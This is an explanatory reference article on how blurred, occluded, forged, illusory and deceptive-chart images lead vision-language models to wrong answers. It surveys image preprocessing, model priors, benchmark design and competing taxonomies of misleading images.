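# How misleading images fool vision-language models: hidden information, restricted views, forged features and illusions

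## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what makes an image misleading

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. A misleading image is one whose content or presentation can lead a model to a wrong answer, even though no algorithm has tuned its pixels to do so. The object in the image may be blurred, half hidden, photographed from an odd angle, or altered so that it defies expectations.

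Models often answer "five" when asked to count the fingers on a six-fingered hand, as Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is Believing?*. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced this mistake inside Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They replaced parts of the network with components whose activity a person can interpret, then worked out which components made each answer more or less likely. Components that respond to hands in general were very active and strongly activated those for "five", while activity in those for the digit six fell to the level of unrelated numbers. The model also has components that take part in visual counting, but the signal from the hand components outweighed theirs. These findings may not hold elsewhere, because the study traced one small model and human experts grouped the components by judgement.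 They do suggest that a model with some ability to count can still give a wrong count.

### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have the three parts that *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes: an image encoder, a small connector, and a language model that writes the answer. The provider's software may shrink the image before any of these parts runs.

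According to OpenAI's documentation, the software for GPT-6 Astra covers a picture with squares of 32 by 32 pixels, called patches, and allows up to 2,500 of them at the "high" detail setting. A picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels would need 4,096 patches, so the software reduces it to 1600 by 1600 to fit. At the "low" setting, the whole picture has to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. A number plate 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide then shrinks to about 13 pixels, less than half the width of a patch, and its characters are lost before the model processes the picture. The default setting keeps nearly all pictures at full size. Anthropic works in steps of 28 pixels and limits a picture to 1,568 tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input, or to 4,784 for its high-resolution models. Google's *Media resolution* page recommends a setting with at most 1,120 tokens for most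 images.

How much shrinking an image reduces accuracy depends on the model and the task. In OpenRouter's company blog post *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 answered 65.2% of 1,730 exam-style questions correctly at low detail and 79.0% at the automatic setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose only from 77.9% to 80.1%. The test, MMMU-Pro Vision, puts the text of the question inside the picture, so shrinking probably lowers scores more than it would with ordinary photographs.

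Some older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, divide an image into tiles. The software shrinks the image until its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, then covers it with squares 512 pixels wide, so an object on a border is split between tiles. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) shows that a model counting tile by tile can count such objects twice. On photographs with few objects, this raised the average answer to 9.9, when the true average was 6.0. A script cut these tiles, rather than a model's own preprocessing, so the result shows that double counting can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in commercial systems.

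The encoder then converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of its surroundings. According to Yang and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B always takes an input of 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The model then pools the patch embeddings into 256 tokens. Each token summarizes an area of 56 by 56 pixels, and that summary has to preserve a narrow gap between two fingers for the model to detect it.

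The connector translates embeddings into a form the language model can take in, and it may compress them further. Of the three open models that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Lost in Embeddings*, LLaVA keeps all 576 patch embeddings, Qwen2.5-VL merges them into 144 and Idefics2 into 64. The researchers took each image's nearest neighbours among the embeddings before the connector and checked how many were still its neighbours afterwards. For LLaVA and Idefics2, about half were. For Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbourhood ranking changed, but such a change can be an improvement. Its embeddings were much better at finding pictures of the same bird species after the connector, with the right species among the top five results 26% of the time, up from 12%. For a second measurement, which is more relevant to misleading images, the researchers trained a separate network to rebuild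 the original embeddings from the connector's output and mapped the patches where it failed. When asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several of the patches that contained the correct answer were among the worst reconstructed.

Finally, the language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and generates an answer word by word, favouring likely continuations. Its priors affect which continuations are likely. A prior is an expectation the model has from training, before it uses the image, such as that hands have five fingers or that chickens have two legs. Priors help when a picture is unclear but cause errors when it clearly shows something unusual.

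### Three kinds of adversarial input

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for inputs with quite different origins. In the narrowest sense it means computed noise. An attacker who has a model's internals searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the correct answer as improbable as possible. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write this as

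δ* = arg max L(x + δ, p, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the image, p the prompt, y the correct answer, L the model's error and δ the change. The condition limits how far any single colour value may move. With ε = 8/255, a typical budget, no value shifts by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a person will hardly notice. The noise does its work mainly through the vision encoder, and Malik and colleagues found that random transformations of the image at the time of use disrupt much of it. No such treatment would remove a sixth finger.

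Images can also mislead a model without an attacker. Fog, motion blur, a bad scan or an upside-down camera can cause errors, and *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models on disturbances like these. OpenAI's list of limitations includes rotated text, panoramas, fisheye photographs and counting.

Other images are chosen or staged to mislead, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, an object photographed against a background of its own colour, or a redrawn optical illusion. Someone can make one with an image editor or a camera, without access to the model. Whether an image is natural or staged depends on its history and the intent behind it. A six-fingered hand can come from an editing program or from a person born with six fingers, and the model receives much the same input either way. Someone who tries hundreds of ordinary, unedited photographs on a model and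 keeps the ones it fails on has also produced a staged set.

This reference concerns natural and staged images. Computed noise has its own literature and its own defences.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

The next section sorts misleading images into eight categories by what is unusual about the picture. These categories don't correspond to causes of error, because a model can misread the same image of a six-fingered hand at different points in the pipeline.

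**The evidence is absent.** The decisive detail is outside the frame, hidden behind another object, or too small to remain visible after the image is resized. The model should decline to answer, but often does not. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by asking questions about pictures they had not supplied. Models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that this happens because the question alone predicts much of the answer, so standard training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images from which the model could learn to object. On this account, when an image is missing, the model fills the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies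 such a question. If this is right, models should also fill in a single missing detail, although the experiment with no picture does not test that directly.

**The evidence is present but the model does not extract it.** Researchers look for where the evidence is lost using probes, which are simple tests that try to read a fact directly from a model's internal numbers. Probes often recover the fact even when the model's written answer is wrong. In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* reported that probes on two small open models solved two simple geometric tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, which suggests that the errors arise in the step that turns features into words rather than in the encoder. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) likewise found that the vision tokens strongly encode the slant of a textured surface.

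*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the failure at that step. In its task, a model matches a marked shape in one picture to one of four in another. With random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but a comparison of its internal representations picked the right shape 74.2% of the time. With shapes that have names, such as stars and circles, the model reached 97.3% when it reasoned in writing. Teaching models invented names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. The encoder seems to capture details that the model then fails to use in its answer because it has no word for them. However, probes show only that some method can recover the information, not that the model could use it without further training.

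**The model extracts the evidence, but a prior overrides it.** This cause shows up as errors that match the expected answer. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. On the altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the usual number. Poor counting would have produced more varied errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results, so recognising the creature in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the prior.

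The researchers also strengthened the models' internal attention to the parts in question, which adds no new information, and accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. This supports the idea that the models had the evidence but underused it. However, the gain is small against a gap of more than 40 points, and in some cases where a model seems to overrule what it saw, it may instead have extracted too little from the image and relied on its prior. The two are hard to tell apart. In a transcript in *CDH-Bench* (2026), a reasoning model looking at a pair of hands repeatedly writes "6 fingers? Wait, no" and then gets the answer wrong.

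**The model reads the image correctly and the question misleads it.** A question can contain a false assumption or suggest one answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, point to earlier tests that paired a picture of a cat smaller than a mouse with the question "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" A wrong "yes" may come from the picture, the wording, or both. Their own questions are neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?"), so a wrong answer is more likely to come from the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues avoid yes/no questions because models tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture contains.

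These failures need different remedies. A sharper image helps when the model fails to extract details from the picture, but it does little against a strong prior. If the evidence is absent from the image, prompting the model to look more closely may only lead it to invent a more detailed answer.

### How to read a benchmark score

Suppose a test consists of 100 photographs of dogs, each with the question "How many legs does this dog have?" and four possible answers. Ninety of the dogs are ordinary, and an editor has given the other ten a fifth leg. Model A always answers "four" and scores 90%. Model B counts the legs and scores 80% on each group and overall. Random guessing would score 25%, and people score 99%. Model A makes no use of the photographs, but someone judging by these overall scores would conclude that it has good vision and that Model B's is worse.

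A blind baseline, the score a model reaches when the tester withholds the images, exposes this problem. For Model A it is 90%, the same as with the images. Real benchmarks have the problem too. Asadi and colleagues found that across six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The baseline depends on how the tester words the prompt. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when it received the question as if an image were attached. Telling the model to guess can therefore make a benchmark seem to depend more on the images than it does.

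The other tool is the control image, a matched picture without the misleading element. Model A was right about all ten dogs before the editor added the legs and about none afterwards, while Model B was right about eight both times. *CounterCount* applies the same design to 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. For illusions, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) states that a reliable model should change its answer when an edit reverses the truth and keep it when an edit does not, but many models give the same answer either way.

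The fall from 91.6% to 49.5% is 42.1 percentage points, or 46 percent of the starting score, and the two figures are sometimes confused in reports. A drop in points should also be compared with how much the images help the model. Saxena and colleagues measure this by subtracting the blind baseline from the normal score, and they call the difference visual gain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it is 48.2 points on MMBench, a general test of perception, and 11.4 on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Losing ten points to image blur would therefore remove about a fifth of the visual gain on MMBench and nearly all of it on MMMU-Pro.

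Human scores also need careful interpretation. People scored 97.5% on *CounterCount*'s altered pictures, but this figure comes from the majority vote of 25 annotators per image. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, so a single person would probably score lower. However, the annotators saw each picture for only a few seconds, which lowers the score.

VIA-Bench, a benchmark of illusions and anomalies by Hou and colleagues, shows why an average score should be reported with its baselines. Chance is 29.13%, the best model scores 69.23% and people score 93.30%. A text-only model scores 39.61% overall, but 87.95% on motion illusions, where the wording probably reveals the answer, and 2.85% on anomalies such as extra fingers, far below chance. Every question includes the option "Not sure", which is never correct. A text-only model that always chose it would score zero, so the 2.85% need not mean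 that the questions push models towards the wrong answer.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The tester groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. A model whose stated confidence is always 95% but which is right 60% of the time has an error of 35 points. Like accuracy, calibration error can hide failures on a small group of images. If Model A attaches 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error is zero over all 100 dogs but 90 points over the ten with five legs.

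## A taxonomy of misleading images and where its boundaries lie

In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted misleading images into eight categories and 21 subcategories. They used the scheme to build TruthfulVQA, a dataset of about 5,000 images, each with three multiple-choice questions. Four categories, which make up about half of the dataset, concern what a viewer can see in the picture. The other four depend more on what the viewer knows or on what the question suggests.

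A team of 50 annotators collected about 4,500 of the images from the web, and image generators produced the other 500. The annotators looked for pictures to fill predefined categories and kept the categories similar in size, from 10.7% of the images for information hiding to 16.2% for feature forgery. These shares therefore do not show how often each kind of image occurs in ordinary use.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how its images were collected and checked. According to the main text, they came mostly from Google Images and Pinterest, and at least five annotators checked each one. According to the appendix, they all came from Unsplash, Getty Images and Wikimedia Commons, and at least three annotators checked each one. This discrepancy makes it hard to trace an edited picture back to its original, which a tester would need as a control image.

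### The eight categories

The table shows the four perceptual categories with examples from the dataset. Fang and colleagues label the last one "eye illusion".

| Category | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information hiding | Distorted visual information | An orange takes the place of a globe |
| | Blur and low resolution | Pixelation makes a person's gender hard to tell |
| | Concealed features and masking | A person holds a giant yellow paint marker where yellow flowers meet green grass, so a yellow patch could be paint or flowers |
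| Perspective restriction | Cropped or partial view | Only part of a hand is visible, so it is unclear what the hand is touching |
| | Unusual camera angle | Seen from the air, a small boat looks as large as a ship |
| | Distortion by natural phenomena | A metal spoon looks bent in water |
| Feature forgery | Manipulated physical features | Eggs with runny whites hang from a clothesline |
| | Confused natural features | A horse has a bird's wings |
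| | Inserted fake objects or elements | A ship stands in the middle of a desert |
| Perceptual illusion | Several possible readings | Sails and clouds together form the shape of a bridge |
| | Optical illusions | Two objects of equal size look unequal between converging lines (the Ponzo illusion) |

The remaining categories are contextual bias, fictional information, imitative falsehood and information forgery. A picture of Stalin and Trump at the same event is an example of information forgery. A model could recognise both men and still accept the picture as genuine, because the flaw is in the dates, which the picture doesn't show. Fictional information includes invented national flags, which only someone who knows the real ones can reject. A picture of a firefighter smiling calmly in front of a blaze is an example of contextual bias, because the smile may make the fire seem less dangerous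 than it is.

Imitative falsehood covers mistakes that people also make. In one example, a viewer assumes two hugging men are brothers when they are a couple, although a picture of a hug can't establish either relationship. In another, the question is about the relationships among three people, but the picture shows two. The wording of that question is misleading, and the picture itself may be ordinary.

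The line between the two halves of the scheme is not strict. One example of contextual bias is a bitten apple that looks whole in a mirror. A model can get this right by examining both the apple and its reflection carefully, without any special knowledge. One example of information forgery is an ancient building beside modern cranes, which is a normal sight wherever builders are restoring a monument.

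### Hiding the real and showing the false

Fang and colleagues trace their categories to Barton Whaley's 1982 paper *Toward a General Theory of Deception*. Whaley drew mainly on examples from war and conjuring, but also on the experience of diplomats, con artists, poker players and others. According to the summary of his theory in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), every deception both hides something real (dissimulation) and shows something false (simulation).

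Hiding and showing each take three forms, which Bell and Whaley (1982) illustrate with animals in *Cheating*. Hiding can be masking, repackaging or dazzling. A polar bear masks itself by blending into the snow, an insect repackages itself by looking like a stick, and an octopus, once spotted, dazzles its predator with ink. Showing can be mimicking, inventing or decoying. A praying mantis mimics a stick to lure its prey, an anglerfish invents a small swimming fish at the end of a filament, and a bird decoys a predator away from its nest by feigning an injury.

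Fang and colleagues say their categories map onto dissimulation and simulation, but never specify which category belongs to which. The names suggest that information hiding is dissimulation and feature forgery is simulation. However, if every deception contains both parts, no category can belong to only one of them. For example, an orange in place of a globe hides the fact that it is an orange and shows a false globe. Whaley himself combined the three forms of hiding with the three of showing to get nine types, rather than sorting deceptions into two groups. The version in *Cheating* is a little looser because it allows for hiding that shows nothing false, which would fit a blurred photograph but not the orange.

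The theory also relies on facts that a picture doesn't contain. The stick insect and the mantis look much alike, but Bell and Whaley separate them by purpose, since the stick insect wants to be left alone and the mantis wants to eat. A model given a photograph of either insect can't see that purpose. Whaley also treated illusions as a kind of misperception separate from deception, so the theory has no obvious place for images without a deceiver, such as the Ponzo illusion or a spoon that looks bent in a glass of water.

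Whaley claimed that the nine types cover all deceptions, and he fitted every trick in an exhaustive list of magic tricks into one of them. The National Research Council pointed out that it was not yet known whether independent judges would sort the tricks the same way. The theory therefore offers useful vocabulary for misleading images, but little reason to prefer eight categories to six or twelve.

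### Hard cases

Many images could fit more than one category, and Fang and colleagues give rules for classifying some of them. One rule separates cropping, a form of perspective restriction, from masking, a form of information hiding. In a cropped view, part of an object is typically missing and another object takes its place, whereas a masked object blends into its surroundings.

This rule doesn't fit the dataset's own example of a partly visible hand, in which no other object has to replace the missing part. It also doesn't make clear how to classify a hand whose fingers are behind a mug. The mug has taken the place of the fingers, which suggests cropping. However, the definition of masking depends on whether an obstruction prevents a full understanding of the scene, and the mug does that too. A simpler test is whether a wider frame or a step to one side would reveal the missing part. It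 would in both hand examples, so both are perspective restriction. A yellow marker among yellow flowers is different because it would be hard to pick out from most positions.

Substituted parts are harder to classify. In one picture an orange replaces a globe, and in another a high-heeled shoe replaces the torso of a cat. Fang and colleagues count the orange as information hiding because it resembles the globe in shape, and the cat as feature forgery because a foreign object has replaced part of a living thing that keeps some of its own features. A picture can meet both criteria. For example, an orange in place of a robin's round body would fit either category. Resemblance also plays a role in the cat picture, where the cat sits beside a real shoe to strengthen the effect.

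The criterion for the orange also makes an image's category depend on which model is tested. An image qualifies if the model fails to recognise the object because the substitute looks so similar, so it would drop out of the category once models improved enough to recognise the orange. A stable category needs a definition based on the picture alone.

The taxonomy splits altered animals between feature forgery and fictional information. Replacing part of an animal with an object counts as forgery, while adding or removing body parts creates an "imaginary species", which counts as fictional. The examples do not follow this rule consistently, since a horse with wings is classed as forgery but a mouse with wings as fictional. The rule also groups a six-legged horse with invented flags and maps, which is awkward because much of the research on priors uses animals with extra legs or ears. A model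 can answer "How many legs does this horse have?" by counting, without knowing any zoology. These pictures are more like the eggs on the clothesline than an invented flag, so they fit better under feature forgery.

The last of these boundaries separates optical illusions from forged physical features. Fang and colleagues define optical illusions as effects of lines, curves and patterns, such as the Ponzo illusion, and forged physical features as changes to real objects, such as a floor painted to look like a trap. But a painted pit also relies on lines and perspective, and in a photograph both the illusion and the altered object become flat patterns. Hou and colleagues draw this boundary differently in VIA-Bench, where they treat the question "Is there a real hole in the image?" as a test of geometric and spatial illusions.

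Fang and colleagues report that, despite these problems, annotators agreed on the category more than 85% of the time for information hiding, feature forgery and perspective restriction, and about 70% of the time for perceptual illusion and imitative falsehood. They give no figures for the other three categories. Random sorting into eight categories of similar size would produce agreement about one time in eight, so even 70% is far above chance.

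The figures probably overstate how clear the boundaries are. Annotators had to confirm that an image was relevant to its theme before it entered the dataset. If Fang and colleagues measured agreement after this step, many borderline images had already been excluded. The annotators were also trained professionals working from shared criteria, and Fang and colleagues warn that the team was culturally homogeneous. A different group might agree less, especially about images that can be read in several ways. Fang and colleagues list overlap between the categories as a limitation and leave it to later versions to resolve.

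### Two other ways to sort the same pictures

Hou and colleagues based the six categories of VIA-Bench on the psychology of illusions and on a preliminary look at where leading models fail. Four of the categories are named after a visual effect. Colour illusions make identical colours look different or different colours look identical. Motion illusions are still images that seem to drift or pulse. In Gestalt illusions, the whole composition affects how its parts look, and the typical task is to find the odd item in a repeated pattern. Geometric and spatial illusions concern length, alignment and whether a figure could exist in three dimensions.

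A fifth category, general visual illusions, covers images that fit none of these, including leaves that resemble birds, mirror tricks and photographs that exploit perspective. The sixth, visual anomalies, consists mainly of hands and feet with extra or missing digits. VIA-Bench divides optical illusions more finely than TruthfulVQA, which has one subcategory for all of them. However, it groups tricks of perspective, composition and occlusion under general visual illusions, while TruthfulVQA spreads them over several categories.

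Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionBench+*, start from the psychologist Richard Gregory's division of illusions into physical, physiological and cognitive ones. They note that the causes of illusions are often unclear, and they sort their own 1,051 images differently, by where an image comes from and what it does in the test:

- 597 photographs of real scenes that contain an illusion
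- 245 images without an illusion
- 164 classic illusions, such as those that psychologists have designed
- 26 Ishihara plates, the dot patterns that doctors use to test for colour blindness
- 19 "trap" images, which look like classic illusions but have different physical properties

The images without an illusion and the traps are useful checks on a model, not kinds of illusion. The images without an illusion test whether a model reports illusions where there are none, and the traps test whether it recites the known answer to a famous figure. But there are only 19 traps, so each image makes up more than 5% of that group.

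Zhang and colleagues also explain their largest group. A photograph flattens a three-dimensional scene, so many different scenes can produce the same picture. In one of their examples, a man with his mouth open seems about to drink from an enormous beer can. The can is an ordinary size, but another person is holding it much closer to the camera. Someone at the scene could judge the distances by using both eyes and moving their head, but someone looking at the photograph has to infer them from perspective, shadows, overlapping objects and knowledge of how large beer cans are. The same explanation fits the small boat in TruthfulVQA, and it gives perspective restriction a firmer basis than Whaley's theory does, because it explains which information is missing and why.

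The three datasets can classify the same picture differently. Hou and colleagues class an Ishihara plate as a colour illusion. Zhang and colleagues put these plates in a separate group and connect them with Gestalt principles, the tendency to group dots that are similar or close together. Under TruthfulVQA's definitions, a number that blends into a field of dots would count as information hiding. A score for "colour illusions" can therefore combine the ability to find a digit among dots with the ability to judge whether two patches have the same colour. Similar category names don't make scores from two benchmarks comparable.

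### Misleading charts

Charts are a harder case, because a chart can mislead even when every number in it is true and every label is legible. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents VisDeception, a benchmark of 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one contains a single misleading design choice. The benchmark covers eight kinds of misleading choice, with 100 pairs for each. Four involve the axes: cutting off part of an axis, inverting it, adding a second one, or stretching or squashing the chart. The other four are three-dimensional pie and donut charts, bubbles out of proportion to the data, chart types that do not suit the data, and confusing colours on maps.

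In one pair of charts, the values increase moderately. The misleading version inverts the vertical axis, so the line falls even though the values still increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, chose "moderate increase" for the normal chart and "moderate decrease" for the inverted one.

Some of these designs resemble categories in TruthfulVQA. Nearly identical map colours hide information, and a three-dimensional pie chart enlarges the front slices much as an unusual camera angle would. The inverted axis fits none of the categories. Its labels are visible, so it hides nothing, and it contains no false feature. It is not information forgery, which covers content that conflicts with known facts, because the data are correct. It is not a perceptual illusion either, because the line does run downwards on the page.

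If the radius of each bubble in a chart is proportional to its value, a value twice as large gets a bubble with four times the area. A viewer who judges that bubble to be four times as large sees it accurately but misreads the data, because they assume that size on the page represents size in the data. An inverted axis misleads in a similar way, because viewers expect higher points to mean larger values. A taxonomy that covered charts would need a category for images that viewers see accurately but interpret by the wrong rule.

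Mahbub and colleagues use a Deception Score to measure how far a misleading design shifts a model's answers away from the correct reading, taking into account the mistakes the model already makes on the normal chart. Ten models were vulnerable, above all to changes in the axes, unsuitable encodings and colour. Mahbub and colleagues then had a multi-agent system extract structured information about the chart before answering, without any hint that the design might be deceptive. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.099 to 0.024. The extra information came from the chart itself, so the model could probably read the labels all along but gave them too little weight. The method helped most of the models, especially the stronger ones. Weaker models may have had trouble extracting the information.

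### How the categories relate to the causes of error

No category of misleading image corresponds to just one of the four causes of error: the image lacks the evidence, the model fails to extract evidence that is present, the model's prior overrides the evidence, or the question is misleading.

**Information hiding** covers at least three problems. Heavy pixelation can destroy the evidence. Light blur or camouflage leaves the evidence in the picture but makes it hard to extract. When an orange replaces a globe, the orange is in full view, and a model that answers "globe" has probably relied on what such scenes usually contain. An average score for the category doesn't show which of these problems a model has.

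**Perspective restriction** includes both pictures that lack the evidence, such as the cropped hand, and pictures that a model can interpret correctly only with prior knowledge. A photograph of a spoon in water shows a bent outline, for example, and a model needs some knowledge of refraction to answer that the spoon is straight.

**Feature forgery** is the opposite case. A model that relies on its prior about horses gives the wrong number of legs, so it should rely on the pixels instead. Training a model to favour the image over its prior could therefore improve its answers on forged features and worsen them on refraction. Many errors in *CounterCount* matched the usual number of legs or ears, which suggests that forgery comes closest to having a single cause, although a model can also miscount. The ship in the desert requires a different ability, which is judging whether a scene is plausible.

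A model can answer questions about **perceptual illusions** correctly for the wrong reason. In the Ponzo illusion, it could compare the sizes in the pixels and find them equal, but a model that remembers the figure from training can answer "equal" without comparing anything. When a picture has several readings, the correct answer depends on the question. For an image of sails and clouds, "What shape do the sails form?" and "What objects are in the picture?" have different answers.

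Hou and colleagues read the written reasoning of several models on VIA-Bench to look for the causes of their errors. Most errors began with a misperception of the image rather than with faulty logic. In other cases, a model described the image correctly but then answered according to what is usually true instead of what it had described. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cases were selected and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

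TruthfulVQA's annotators wrote two misleading questions and one plainly worded question for every image, even though only one subcategory, the one with the question about three people, is defined by false wording. Only the plainly worded question allows a reasonable comparison between kinds of images.

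## Blur, low resolution and other loss of image quality

A picture can lose quality in the camera, in storage or when software resizes it. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and noise adds random variation to pixel values. JPEG compression discards fine variation to save space, and downsampling merges several pixels into one. Resampling is the general term for computing new pixels from old ones to enlarge, shrink or warp a picture.

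### How damage affects the patches

The harm depends largely on the size of the relevant detail. If noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging over a patch of 14 by 14 pixels reduces it by a factor of 14, the square root of 196. An encoder can therefore still detect large shapes and colours in a noisy picture. But the stroke of a letter may be only two or three pixels wide, which leaves few pixels to average over.

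Test results fit this account. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, applied severe noise to the images given to a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, but only from 60.2% to 47.3% on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

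Downsampling can remove a detail completely. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) presents pairs of pictures that differ at full size but become bit-for-bit identical after a model's own software resizes them. The construction worked for all ten pairs tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Such pairs are artificial, but they show that no prompt or better language model can recover a difference that resizing has removed.

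In other cases most of the harm comes from a few patches. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave models pictures damaged by blur, noise or low light, then replaced some of the internal image tokens with those from the undamaged picture. In four models, replacing the 12 to 23 most important tokens achieved half the effect of replacing them all. When tokens were replaced in random order, the same effect took four to fifteen times as many. The repair also stopped working beyond a certain layer of the language model, probably because the answer no longer depended on the image tokens. The method requires the undamaged picture, so it can only be used for diagnosis.

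The kinds of damage that most affect a model can also differ from those that look worst to people. Reducing a picture's brightness to a tenth makes it look almost black but leaves about 26 of the 256 brightness levels and keeps every edge in place. Shifting pixels by a small distance barely changes how a picture looks but disturbs the fine structure inside each patch.

### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues altered pictures in 49 ways to compare many kinds of damage on the same questions. They applied 42 of these, including blur, noise, fog, compression and warping, at three severities. The other seven, such as conversion to greyscale, have only one level, making 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main results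 come from nine models that answer directly, without extended reasoning.

The table shows how many percentage points two of the families lost on MMBench at low, medium and high severity.

| Damage | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
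| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Most mild image damage had little effect on scores. On MMBench, the score fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a low-severity alteration. The main exception was glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass by displacing and smoothing nearby pixels. At its mildest setting, it lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. Reducing brightness to a tenth lowered scores by only 1.6 points, according to the paper's opening comparison.

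The figure for darkening may be too low, because a later breakdown gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone. Even that is well below the 7.0 points the same models lost under mild glass blur. JPEG compression contrasts more clearly with blur, since both model families in the table lost less than one point under heavy compression.

"Mild" is also a doubtful label for this glass blur. Saxena and colleagues list only one setting for it, the strength of the smoothing, and the losses shrink as that strength increases. If displaced pixels cause the losses, stronger smoothing may partly hide the displacement, so the "low" setting could be the most damaging of the three. The researchers chose the severity levels themselves and report no human scores, so the study doesn't establish how hard people would find the same pictures.

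Saxena and colleagues also compared severity levels within each kind of damage. A more severe setting lowered accuracy less than a milder one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour because each alteration is fixed and repeatable, but a different sample of questions could change the order. Mild damage turned an average of 1.8% of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. With 869 questions, changes at that rate can shift a model's score by about a point through chance, and many of the reversals could be this small. On average, the high settings still lowered MMBench accuracy about six times as much as the low ones. Severity is a poor guide to harm mainly when comparing different kinds of damage.

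The paper's conclusion that models tolerate noise and colour changes but not spatial changes has some exceptions. Strong shot noise lowered the scores of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by more than 12 points. Inverting the colours lowered scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, about as much as turning the picture upside down. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because inversion changes the correct answer to a question such as "What colour is the car?"

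Saxena and colleagues suggest that spatial changes do more harm because they disturb the patterns that encoders have learned to expect within a patch. There may also be other causes. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) notes that a small resize can change both the pixels and how the software divides the picture, so either could explain a drop in accuracy after resizing. In *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), adding blank space along only one dimension of a picture reduced accuracy by 5–18%, while padding both dimensions reduced it by at most 10% despite producing more tokens. The padding didn't change the picture's content, so the unusual proportions probably disrupted the model's record of where each patch belongs.

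### What "upsample" probably does

The largest drop in the study, 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B, came from an alteration called "upsample". It was the worst of the 133 settings on MMBench for every model. Saxena and colleagues describe it only as interpolation by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, and attribute the harm to resampling artefacts. They don't say whether they then cropped the enlarged picture or returned it to its original size.

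Enlargement alone probably did not cause such a large loss. Gemma-3-12B lost 32.1 points, but if it resizes every picture to a fixed size, as Gemma-3-4B does, its software would undo most of the enlargement. In *Can't Find Waldo*, several models improved when the researchers enlarged pictures by a factor of 1.5, although others got worse immediately. In VLM-RobustBench, all nine models got worse at that factor.

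Loss of detail doesn't explain the drop either. The benchmark's strongest "downsample" setting reduces a picture to 15% of its size, which removes more detail than shrinking it by a factor of 6. Yet it lowered the four families' scores by only 5 to 10 points on average.

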